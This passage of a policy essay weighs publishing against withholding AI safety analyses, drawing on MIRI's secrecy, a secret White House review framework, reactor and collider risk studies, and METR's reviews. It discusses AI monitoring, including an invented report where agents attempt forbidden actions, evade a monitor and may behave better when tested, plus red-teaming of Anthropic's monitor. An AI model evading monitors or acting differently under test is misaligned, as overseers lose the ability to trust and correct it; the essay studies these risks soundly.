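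Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, each knows only its own, and in the third, each knows both states' capabilities. The first is always at least as safe as the second, because a state that doesn't know its own capability has little reason to think that cutting corners on safety is worth the risk.

Making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk. If the states learn that they are far apart in capability, the laggard has less reason to take risks and the leader can be more careful. If they learn that they are close, both take less care. For example, when *m* is extremely high, the slightly better performer is certain to win, and the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With *η* at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5. A lead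 of 0.09 gives a level of 0.1, and so a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

In the paper's plotted example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found public knowledge more dangerous, but it assumed that the best performer always wins. The new result suggests that openness about capabilities makes a race safer early on, when luck matters a lot, and more dangerous near the end.

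Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War examples to illustrate the dangers of both secrecy and disclosure. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans built quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented much of the race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, however, showed the Americans that a close rival had beaten them, and they sped up a programme that had been running late. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race.

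These cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, and *m* is difficult to measure by the paper's own account. The model also holds each state's budget and knowledge fixed and leaves out agreements between states. Someone who thinks frontier AI is in its last stages could use the model to argue for keeping capability results from rivals, while someone who expects many more surprises could use it to argue for publishing those results.

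"Public" in this model means that the rivals know, whether or not anyone else does, so two developers who exchange capability results in confidence are in the public case. If both send their results only to a regulator, they stay in the private case, and the regulator learns how close they are without telling either of them. The model therefore gives some support for reporting capabilities confidentially to governments. It gives much less reason to hide a description of safeguards that doesn't reveal how capable the AI system is.

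### A research institute stops publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on the theory of safe AI, put some of these ideas into practice. MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

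The institute had started a new research programme in 2017, and worried that a deep enough insight into how to control AI might also help people build more powerful AI. It thought nobody could reliably predict which insights would do so. Nate Soares, its executive director, added that researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought because they hadn't yet checked whether the ideas would be safe to share. The researchers reported that they could think more freely in closed rooms and at retreats. Soares also thought that half-formed ideas would be little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time away from research.

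MIRI said it expected the policy to make recruiting and fundraising harder, reduce feedback from scientists elsewhere, and limit how much it could help other researchers. It called these drawbacks substantial but still expected the policy to speed up its work. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described the policy as a break with the openness of computer science. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would at least generate data on the consequences.

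In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the institute had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Most of the institute's other work remained private by default. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute had turned towards policy and public outreach, work that needed readers.

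Ambitious theoretical research often fails, and no open version of the programme exists for comparison, so blaming secrecy for the failure would be unfair. But if the theory was wrong, outside critics might have noticed before 2020. Because so much of the work stayed private, other researchers also had little chance to work out which of Soares's three explanations was right, or to avoid repeating the attempt.

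### A secret framework for reviewing models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished a framework for these voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline but declined to reveal its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they also wouldn't say who had seen it. The White House briefed companies privately on 4 August.

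A column in Semafor defended the secrecy by arguing that the framework's real purpose was to give the government advance knowledge of what new models could do, including in cyber attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. It added that the science of testing models was still too immature for anyone to certify one as safe, so there wasn't much to hide yet. Another possible defence is that a developer who knew the test questions could train its model to pass.

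The same column acknowledged the objection that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. Other critics worried about competition. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company that hadn't attended the briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part. In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, and argued that the secrecy therefore favoured the big companies.

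In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepted that a government may reasonably review powerful models before release, but she objected that officials with no published criteria can decide cases based on relationships or politics. She pointed out that the government had used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days that summer, so a developer might well hesitate to refuse a nominally voluntary review. She also saw a better arrangement in export controls, where officials have for decades published the technical thresholds at which the rules on encryption and computer hardware apply, while keeping their methods of assessment classified. A developer could then find out whether the government expected to review its model, but not how to pass the review.

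CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still confidential. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI submitted its new Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". But neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had changed anything because of the review.

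## The case for publishing the reasoning and withholding the dangerous detail

Under the export controls that De Mooy praised, officials disclose which products are covered but keep secret how they assess them. Some people would treat AI safety analyses similarly, publishing the premises, methods and conclusions but withholding the details that someone would need to do harm. Anthropic takes roughly this view. Since it can't publish everything, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

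### What a critic needs and what an attacker needs

A critic needs to see the assumptions, how the tests worked and the results to judge whether a conclusion is right. An attacker needs only a method that works, whether or not the argument is sound. If the two mostly need different parts of the analysis, an author can publish the reasoning and withhold the method.

METR's objections to Anthropic's section on automated research were all about reasoning and method. It thought a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its sample size, framing and the granularity of its questions. It also thought the argument had missed a way for AI research to speed up substantially. None of these objections would help anyone attack a computer system. But METR had seen some of the unpublished evidence through other work with the company, and a reader with only a short summary might not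 have known enough to object.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares the division to drug trials. Drug companies withhold how they synthesise a drug but publish their trial protocols, the harm patients suffered and the statistical analysis they planned in advance. The comparison is helpful but makes the division look a little easier than it is. A patient's side effects reveal nothing about how to make the drug, whereas a safety test often consists of getting a model to do the dangerous thing, so the test record may contain instructions for doing it.

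An editor can sometimes separate the reasoning from the dangerous detail. *Chain of Risk* (2026) examines cases where unsafe material appears in a model's written reasoning, its final answer or both. The published excerpts leave out procedures, materials and ways around safeguards, but they keep the model's name, the type of failure and enough context to show what went wrong. Readers can follow the paper's claim about where the unsafe material appeared without seeing the material, but they have to trust the researchers' judgment that it was dangerous.

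Some people who study catastrophic risks argue more broadly that open discussion of what might go wrong helps those planning against catastrophes more than it helps attackers, provided it leaves out technical detail. Planners need to know about all the serious risks because money spent on one isn't available for another, while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one. Groups that each study one danger in secret can't compare it with the others.

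Others reply that the general idea can be the hard part to think of, as with Bostrom's idea hazards, and that experts underestimate how much a warning teaches less clever people. A criminal who would never have thought of a weapon may get the idea from a report that specialists find obvious. By one account, al-Qaeda began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them.

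### Defenders first

An author who can't cleanly separate the reasoning from the dangerous detail can still choose who reads a passage first. One rule is to release information in the way that gives defenders the most advantage over people who would misuse it. That will often mean publishing, because nobody wants to misuse the information, or the people who do already have it, or the author has no private way to reach the defenders.

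Under the rule, an author compares publishing with a private warning, rather than only with silence. Suppose that telling everyone about a fault would prevent 100 units of harm and cause 30, for a net benefit of 70 over saying nothing. If privately warning 20 engineers would prevent 90 units and cause none, the author should do that instead. But if she knows only some of the engineers who need the warning, and telling them would prevent just 50 units, she should publish.

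Computer security has a similar convention. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company that makes the software, and publishes if the company doesn't respond. The prospect of publication gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. But defenders who withhold their discoveries learn more slowly from each other, while criminals may be trading techniques freely.

Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed assumes that someone can fix it. A weakness in the way all current models learn might have no known remedy, so the delay could be indefinite. Navaie would let authors delay release only if they say publicly that they are withholding something, explain why, and name a date or condition for reconsidering.

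An author who isn't sure whether an idea is dangerous can consult a few people first and gradually consult more, as companies send a software update to a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. But the first people she asks will probably be her friends, who may judge the idea too leniently.

### Four levels of disclosure

For embedded assessments, Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure. They assume that the developer always receives the full findings.

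| What the evaluator publishes | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even that a review took place | Least exposure of vulnerabilities and trade secrets, so developers are more willing to take part | No public pressure to fix anything |
| A statement giving the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates | People know that an outsider looked | People may assume that all was well |
| A summary of the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers can judge how far to trust the review, and it may take less work to prepare | Readers can't check the evidence |
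| A detailed report that adds methods, specific findings, evidence and open questions | Readers can find gaps in the reasoning, and other developers can learn from it | More sensitive material to argue over, possible delay, and less willing developers |

They recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter, which matches California's default schedule for developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they are unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions. The developer would then publish a list of the recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out, and its reasons for declining the rest.

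The statement about cuts is the easiest of these terms to meet and perhaps the most useful. If an evaluator says that the cuts don't affect her conclusion, readers can treat the published argument as complete and challenge it. If she says they do, readers at least know they are relying on her judgement.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings, so that the public would learn only the review's purpose and dates. They think the clause could persuade more developers to take part, but that it would hide the worst results. If developers used it to hide bad results, the public would soon take a bare statement that a review had happened as a sign that the findings were bad.

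Existing reports fall short of the recommendation. The August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in described its methods, evidence and limits, and explained how much the redactions mattered. But OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement, so readers saw that detail only because OpenAI allowed it. The review of OpenAI's monitoring gave the public only a broad summary, though METR and Redwood Research said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, according to The Straits Times.

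Governments could receive more detail than the public. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would send officials a largely unredacted report when a problem is especially serious or the developer has failed to deal with it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, would routinely give regulators reports that are as complete as reasonably possible, and redact the public summaries. They would also require each report to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. Routine reports let a regulator notice a slow decline that reports on single emergencies would miss, but they create a large store of secrets that could be stolen.

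### Dividing a report

An invented six-sentence risk report shows how a developer whose AI agents work under an automated monitor might publish its reasoning and withhold the dangerous detail.

| Sentence | Public | Vetted experts | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Our agents are unlikely to cause serious harm in the next three months. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The best argument against this is that the agents may recognise our tests and behave better in them. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
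| 3. Our monitor caught 352 of 400 staged attempts at forbidden actions. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Forty of the 48 misses came through a gap in one component, which Annex A names and which we will repair by 1 June. | After the repair, without the component's name | Now, in full | Now, in full |
| 5. Annex B contains all 400 attempts and our scoring rules. | The scoring rules and a few attempts that no longer work | Everything | Everything, on request |
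| 6. An agent invented a training method that cuts computing costs by 40 per cent, so our next model may outgrow the monitor sooner than we planned. | Only that an agent's work may bring the next model sooner | The method, on the company's premises | The sentence now, and the method on request |

The first three sentences let a critic find a gap in the report's argument without revealing how attempts get past the monitor. The monitor missed 12 per cent of the staged attempts. If real attempts resemble the staged ones and the agents make ten of them, the probability that at least one gets past the monitor is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72 per cent. The claim that serious harm is unlikely must therefore depend on the agents rarely trying anything forbidden, or on a single success doing little damage. The report offers no evidence for either.

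The fourth sentence should wait, because an attacker could learn from it that one gap accounts for most of the misses and is still open. If the repair stops all 40 of those misses, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through falls to 18 per cent. Until June the public will therefore think the monitor is worse than it soon will be, so withholding doesn't always make the company look better. The component's name should be withheld for longer if other developers use the component and haven't checked it.

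Publishing every staged attempt would give attackers ideas to try elsewhere and would let a developer train its models to pass the test. But outsiders need to know how the company wrote and scored the attempts, since 400 easy ones would prove little. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It discusses an argument by Google's AI laboratory that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly pursue goals of its own. The paper accepts that developers may need to restrict infrastructure layouts, sensitive details of monitors and proprietary test material. But it argues that some form of open review would still have substantial value, partly because other researchers could then test whether the same reasoning holds for other models.

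In the sixth sentence, the reasoning can't be separated from the dangerous detail. A critic would want to know whether the training method is new, whether the saving holds for large models, and how much help the agent had. She can't find out without seeing the method, but a rival who saw it could build a more dangerous model sooner. Even from the 40 per cent figure alone, rivals would learn that a large saving exists and is worth looking for. If both the method and the figure are withheld, the public has only the company's word. Experts could read the method and publish their verdict, but the public would then have to trust the experts.

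In a November 2026 report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that disclosing what drove the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and would worsen the risks that worried METR.

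The public got some of the evidence, including a result from Anthropic's own index of test scores and some informal staff polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. METR also reported seeing no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that it had revised its view of the possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident in that conclusion. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of those obstacles was among the material cut. Outside critics therefore couldn't check the analysis, though their help could have been especially useful there.

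### Weak reasoning behind the cuts

People who want everything published object that an author can cut material to hide a bad argument as easily as to withhold a dangerous fact. If the main evidence is missing, readers can't tell whether the argument is strong. Kokotajlo's group turned down a system of redacted auditors' reports because it feared bad regulation more than leaks.

A reviewer who has read both the public and private versions of a report can check whether the public one is misleading. METR read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other unpublished data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reader of the public version alone would have had little chance of noticing the understatement,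 though METR's conclusion doesn't prove that the redactions caused it. Anthropic had earlier supplied drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Reviewers who check redactions can still miss evidence that never entered the draft. When METR reviewed the February section on automated research, it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the unpublished evidence behind that section.

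Navaie worries that an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". To prevent this, a committee would have to sign a form for every restriction. The form would state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a smaller cut or controlled access would be enough, what level of disclosure applies, and when the committee will review the restriction. A public log would record that the restriction exists. This would make it harder to black out a page because it is embarrassing. But the form covers only the danger of the passage, not whether the argument still holds without it. A committee could honestly complete the form to withhold the sixth sentence of the invented report and still leave readers with an unsupported claim. The form would work better alongside the evaluator's statement about whether the cuts affect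 the conclusions.

### Harmless pieces that add up

People who favour secrecy have the opposite worry, that an editor will pass several facts as harmless and an attacker will combine them. Suppose an attack requires three details, and each quarterly report has a 10 per cent chance of revealing each one. A single report would reveal all three with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so its editor would see almost no risk. After eight reports, the chance that any given detail has come out is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent, and the chance that all three have is about 18 per cent.

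The calculation assumes that old details stay useful. If the company changes its systems so often that last quarter's details are useless, the chance over two years is less than 1 per cent. Frequent reports about a monitor that engineers rebuild every few months are therefore safer than frequent reports about a building or a computer chip.

The amount published can matter even when no single piece is revealing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that training data is mainly a concern when a developer shares it in bulk, so evaluators could examine a sample at little risk. But if several evaluators publish different samples every quarter, the samples may eventually make up a large part of the dataset.

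An editor can look for dangerous combinations of details by checking each new report against everything the company has already released. This won't catch a combination split between Anthropic's report and OpenAI's, because neither company sees what the other is about to publish. A regulator that received nearly complete reports from every developer could look for such combinations before the public versions came out.

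## Whether outside critics find errors that closed review misses

Some risk analyses started out secret and later became public, and others went through both closed and open review. These cases give some idea of who found particular mistakes, how long it took, and whether anyone changed a decision as a result. They can't show how often outsiders catch errors, because nobody can count the errors that stayed hidden.

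### Two studies of reactor accidents

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate of the harm a major reactor accident could do. The study, known as WASH-740, gave a worst case of 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Companies then began planning much larger reactors, and the commission asked its Brookhaven laboratory for an update. According to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the 1965 update raised the figures to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion.

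WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says officials kept the update secret for eight years because they feared more opposition to new reactors. It says they released the update in 1973 only after the Union of Concerned Scientists, another campaign group, made a freedom of information request. WISE may be a poor judge of the officials' motives because it opposes the industry, but the delay was long whatever the reason.

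Closed review worked in one respect, since the commission's own laboratory discovered without outside help that the 1957 figures were far too low for the new reactors. But for eight years anyone arguing about a proposed plant could cite only the old figures. WASH-740 also lacked a proper calculation of how likely an accident was, so higher casualty figures alone couldn't show that a reactor was too dangerous to build.

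The commission addressed that question in the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, directed by the engineering professor Norman Rasmussen. It published a draft in 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version in 1975. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

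Outsiders could examine this study as soon as the draft appeared. In 1975, a group convened by the American Physical Society found that the draft had badly underestimated cancer deaths in the years after an accident, and the final version gave a higher figure. Other critics thought the study gave its estimates with far too much precision. After congressional hearings, the regulator appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included Frank von Hippel, the critic of secret science advice, and people who had worked for the government or the industry.

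The Lewis group reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. It also thought the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall estimate of risk reliable. This policy outcome came more than four years after the draft.

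Public critics had found the main weaknesses well before 1978, but the regulator acted only when reviewers it had appointed confirmed them. The Lewis group had also praised Rasmussen's methods and wanted the regulator to use them more. The critics' success may have led some people to dismiss all of WASH-1400 because of its bad summary, and so to miss its finding that small coolant leaks were a bigger danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. In March 1979 a small leak led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

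### The chance that the argument is wrong

Physicists published their safety arguments before they switched on two large particle colliders. Some people worried that the first, which opened at Brookhaven in 2000, might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group calculated from this that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million.

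Adrian Kent, another physicist, pointed out that in a world of six billion people this limit still allowed an expected 120 deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allowed 60,000. The limits alone gave much less reassurance than some of the physicists had suggested. Kent didn't claim that the collider was dangerous, since the true probability could be far below either limit and the physicists also had theoretical arguments. A journal published his paper in 2004, four years after the collider started running.

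The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a new worry about tiny black holes. Critics objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Most physicists expected such black holes to evaporate at once, but nobody had ever observed this. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published an argument that answered the objection without relying on evaporation. Very dense stars would stop even fast black holes, and those stars have survived for a very long time. The critics' objections led to a better safety argument but did not change the decision to run the collider, which started that year as planned.

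*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster, but that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. It would be a mistake to take such a number at face value. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain, an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

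P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the chance of disaster is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is seriously flawed, and the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 10,000. The possibility that the argument is sound adds about 10⁻⁴⁰ to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷. The total is about one in ten million, which in a world of eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. The total would be about the same if Mangano had given 10⁻²⁰ instead of 10⁻⁴⁰.

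The second and third numbers are invented, and the third could easily be much too high, because a collider can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Someone who put the chance of disaster at only one in a billion if the argument failed would get a total of 10⁻¹³.

Outside critics can reduce the chance that a flaw remains. If hostile critics searched for years without finding a flaw, and this made one ten times less likely, the total in the example would fall to 10⁻⁸. A second argument that fails independently of the first could lower the total much more. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed with probability 10⁻⁸, and the total falls to about 10⁻¹¹. The critics of the Geneva collider may therefore have helped more by prompting the argument from dense stars than they would have by rechecking the old arguments.

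The same calculation matters more in AI, where arguments for safety are newer and weaker. Suppose a developer estimates in its safety case that the chance of serious harm is one in a million. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the safety case is flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, the total chance of serious harm is about 1 in 2,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a reviewer should look for flaws instead of refining the one-in-a-million estimate.

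### A pandemic committee before and after it published

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, advises British ministers in a crisis. When Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, the public couldn't see SAGE's minutes or a list of its members. The government released some papers in March, the membership list in early May and the minutes at the end of May.

SAGE's early advice assumed that the country could slow the epidemic but not suppress it, and it underestimated how far the virus had already spread. More than 200 outside scientists called for stronger measures in an open letter on 14 March, and the government announced a lockdown nine days later. But the letter may have made little difference, because SAGE was already receiving worse data and modellers at Imperial College published alarming projections on 16 March.

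*Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021), a review of these events by two parliamentary committees, found that the early policy was wrong and that ministers had followed the scientific advice they received. The committees thought the agreement between ministers and advisers showed "a degree of groupthink" that had made Britain slow to learn from other countries, especially in East Asia. They wanted ministers and outsiders to challenge the advice more. This is some evidence that a closed group can share a mistake, but some outsiders were no quicker than SAGE to see this one, and they are easily forgotten.

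The second wave gives a rough comparison. On 21 September SAGE put a short national lockdown at the top of a list of measures for ministers to consider, but ministers chose milder ones. The public learned of the advice when the government released the papers on 12 October, and the leader of the opposition called for a short lockdown the next day. The prime minister announced a second lockdown on 31 October.

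Publication came three weeks late. It showed people that ministers had gone against the advice, but it didn't reveal an error by the advisers. It's also unclear whether the public argument changed the decision, since infections were rising fast enough to force one. Scientists knew far more about the virus in the autumn than in March, so comparing SAGE's advice before and after it published can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of that added knowledge.

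### A forecast with its working shown

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, its first big scenario, in April 2025. It released the models and code behind its forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers. In June a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique.

One of the models used a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The authors thought the horizon might grow so fast that each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *D* months, the total time for all the doublings is:

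*D* + 0.9*D* + 0.81*D* + … = 10*D*

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The starting point doesn't appear in the formula, so an AI that could handle only one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could handle one-hour tasks. titotal thought this made the model useless as a forecast. titotal also showed that a curve the group had used to publicise its forecast didn't match the model's output.

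Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepted some of the criticisms, including the one about the curve, but still thought that growth of this kind was plausible. An outsider had thus found real faults in under three months. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. The group attributed most of this change not to those faults but to expecting less help from AI in research before that point.

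Other readers compared the forecast with events. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, while the steepest curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. By METR's later method, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model from the end of that year, had a horizon of about 42 minutes.

That seemed to count against the forecast, but when METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Mowshowitz judged this to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He was discussing the speed of research and the commenter was discussing the length of tasks, so both could be right. Finding a flaw in an argument removes a reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

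### METR's correction

METR, which measures the time horizons that such forecasts rely on, had to correct its own figures in March 2026. It gives each model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, the horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours, the predicted success rate on one-hour tasks is 82 per cent if the slope is 0.6 and 92 per cent if it is 1.

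METR meant to choose the *h* and *β* that best fitted the results. But its calculation included a penalty for steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. This tended to lower the 50 per cent horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), credited to Alexander Barry, reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

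Barry doesn't say who found the mistake, and neither does METR in the list of updates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* or the brief mention in its *Progress Report* (2026). We therefore can't credit the correction to either outside critics or internal review. If METR used the penalty from its first results in March 2025, the mistake lasted about a year in one of the best-known measurements in AI.

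METR shares its analysis code and data, and at least one outsider had already studied them closely. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used them to show that four different growth curves fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. It described several of METR's unusual choices but not the penalty.

The discussion that followed also revealed errors by the critic, who had said that METR's 80 per cent figures describe a task of average difficulty for its length. METR's staff replied that the figures come closer to describing a task picked at random, and the critic agreed that the statement was wrong. A statistician who works with METR also explained that some task times came from people who had done the task, while others were estimates. The data file recorded which were which, but under an unclear name, and the critic had treated them all alike. Even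 with complete data, readers may make mistakes if they can't ask the people who collected it.

The statistician was surprised that critics hadn't made more of the estimated times, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had disclosed that METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Outsiders did notice other weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range of the best models of 2025. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued that the sample of people whose times were measured was very small and biased, and that METR had been less open about this than about how unrealistic the tasks were.

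Later in the year, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent.

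Barry's own checks mostly pointed the other way. He estimated that allowing for errors in the task times would cut Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though he was very unsure. He also found that the horizon fell to about seven hours when he left out the tasks published online, which could have meant that Anthropic had trained the model on those tasks. METR asked, and Anthropic said it hadn't. An outsider with the same data could have found the drop but might not have got an answer from Anthropic.

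None of these analyses is known to have changed a decision, and the March correction probably shouldn't have changed one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. A 20 per cent change is small compared with that range. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of METR's main authors had already warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

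### Novices in a biology laboratory

Reviewers can't find some errors just by reading an analysis. By 2025 AI models were beating expert virologists in written tests, and developers were adding safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices do dangerous work. Critics replied that answering questions is very different from working in a lab. The test scores alone were unlikely to settle the dispute.

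In February 2026 a research group called Active Site published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks over several weeks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

This was evidence against the strongest claims about those models, but the percentages correspond to only about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95 per cent range for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial couldn't rule out that AI nearly doubles a novice's chance of success. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the models were already old when the results came out.

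The trial needed outside researchers, money, a laboratory and volunteers, but not access to a developer's secrets. Researchers knew what to test because the earlier claims had been published, but a wide readership wasn't necessary and couldn't have replaced the experiment.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence for closed review comes from March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks acting as an attacker (red-teaming) to test part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

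Even an expert reader of a published report could not have found these problems, because finding them required testing the live system. Yet Anthropic's own engineers had at least as much access and hadn't found them. They may have been too busy, or may have shared assumptions about how the monitor would fail. Either way, both the tester's access and independence contributed to the result. This partly supports Kantrowitz's view that institutions need outside critics, though a single critic working in confidence was enough here.

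Evaluators with close access can still have too few people to review the material. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More people could have read more of the records, but they would have needed permission.

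METR's November study of Anthropic also shows what outsiders miss with only public information. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed. The results from Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out. Including them raised one estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Having more people study the public results would not have corrected the mistake, because the necessary evidence was inside the company.

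### Access or readers

A hypothetical example shows when a developer would gain more from publishing than from letting in another evaluator. Suppose the developer's safeguards and safety case contain 100 faults, of which 40 are visible in the documents it could publish and 60 can be found only by someone working inside. An embedded evaluator finds half of each kind. Publication attracts enough careful readers to find all 40 visible faults.

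| Who reviews | Faults found when 40 are visible | Faults found when 60 are visible |
|---|---|---|
| The public only | 40 | 60 |
| One embedded evaluator | 50 | 50 |
| One embedded evaluator and the public | 70 | 80 |
| Two independent embedded evaluators | 75 | 75 |

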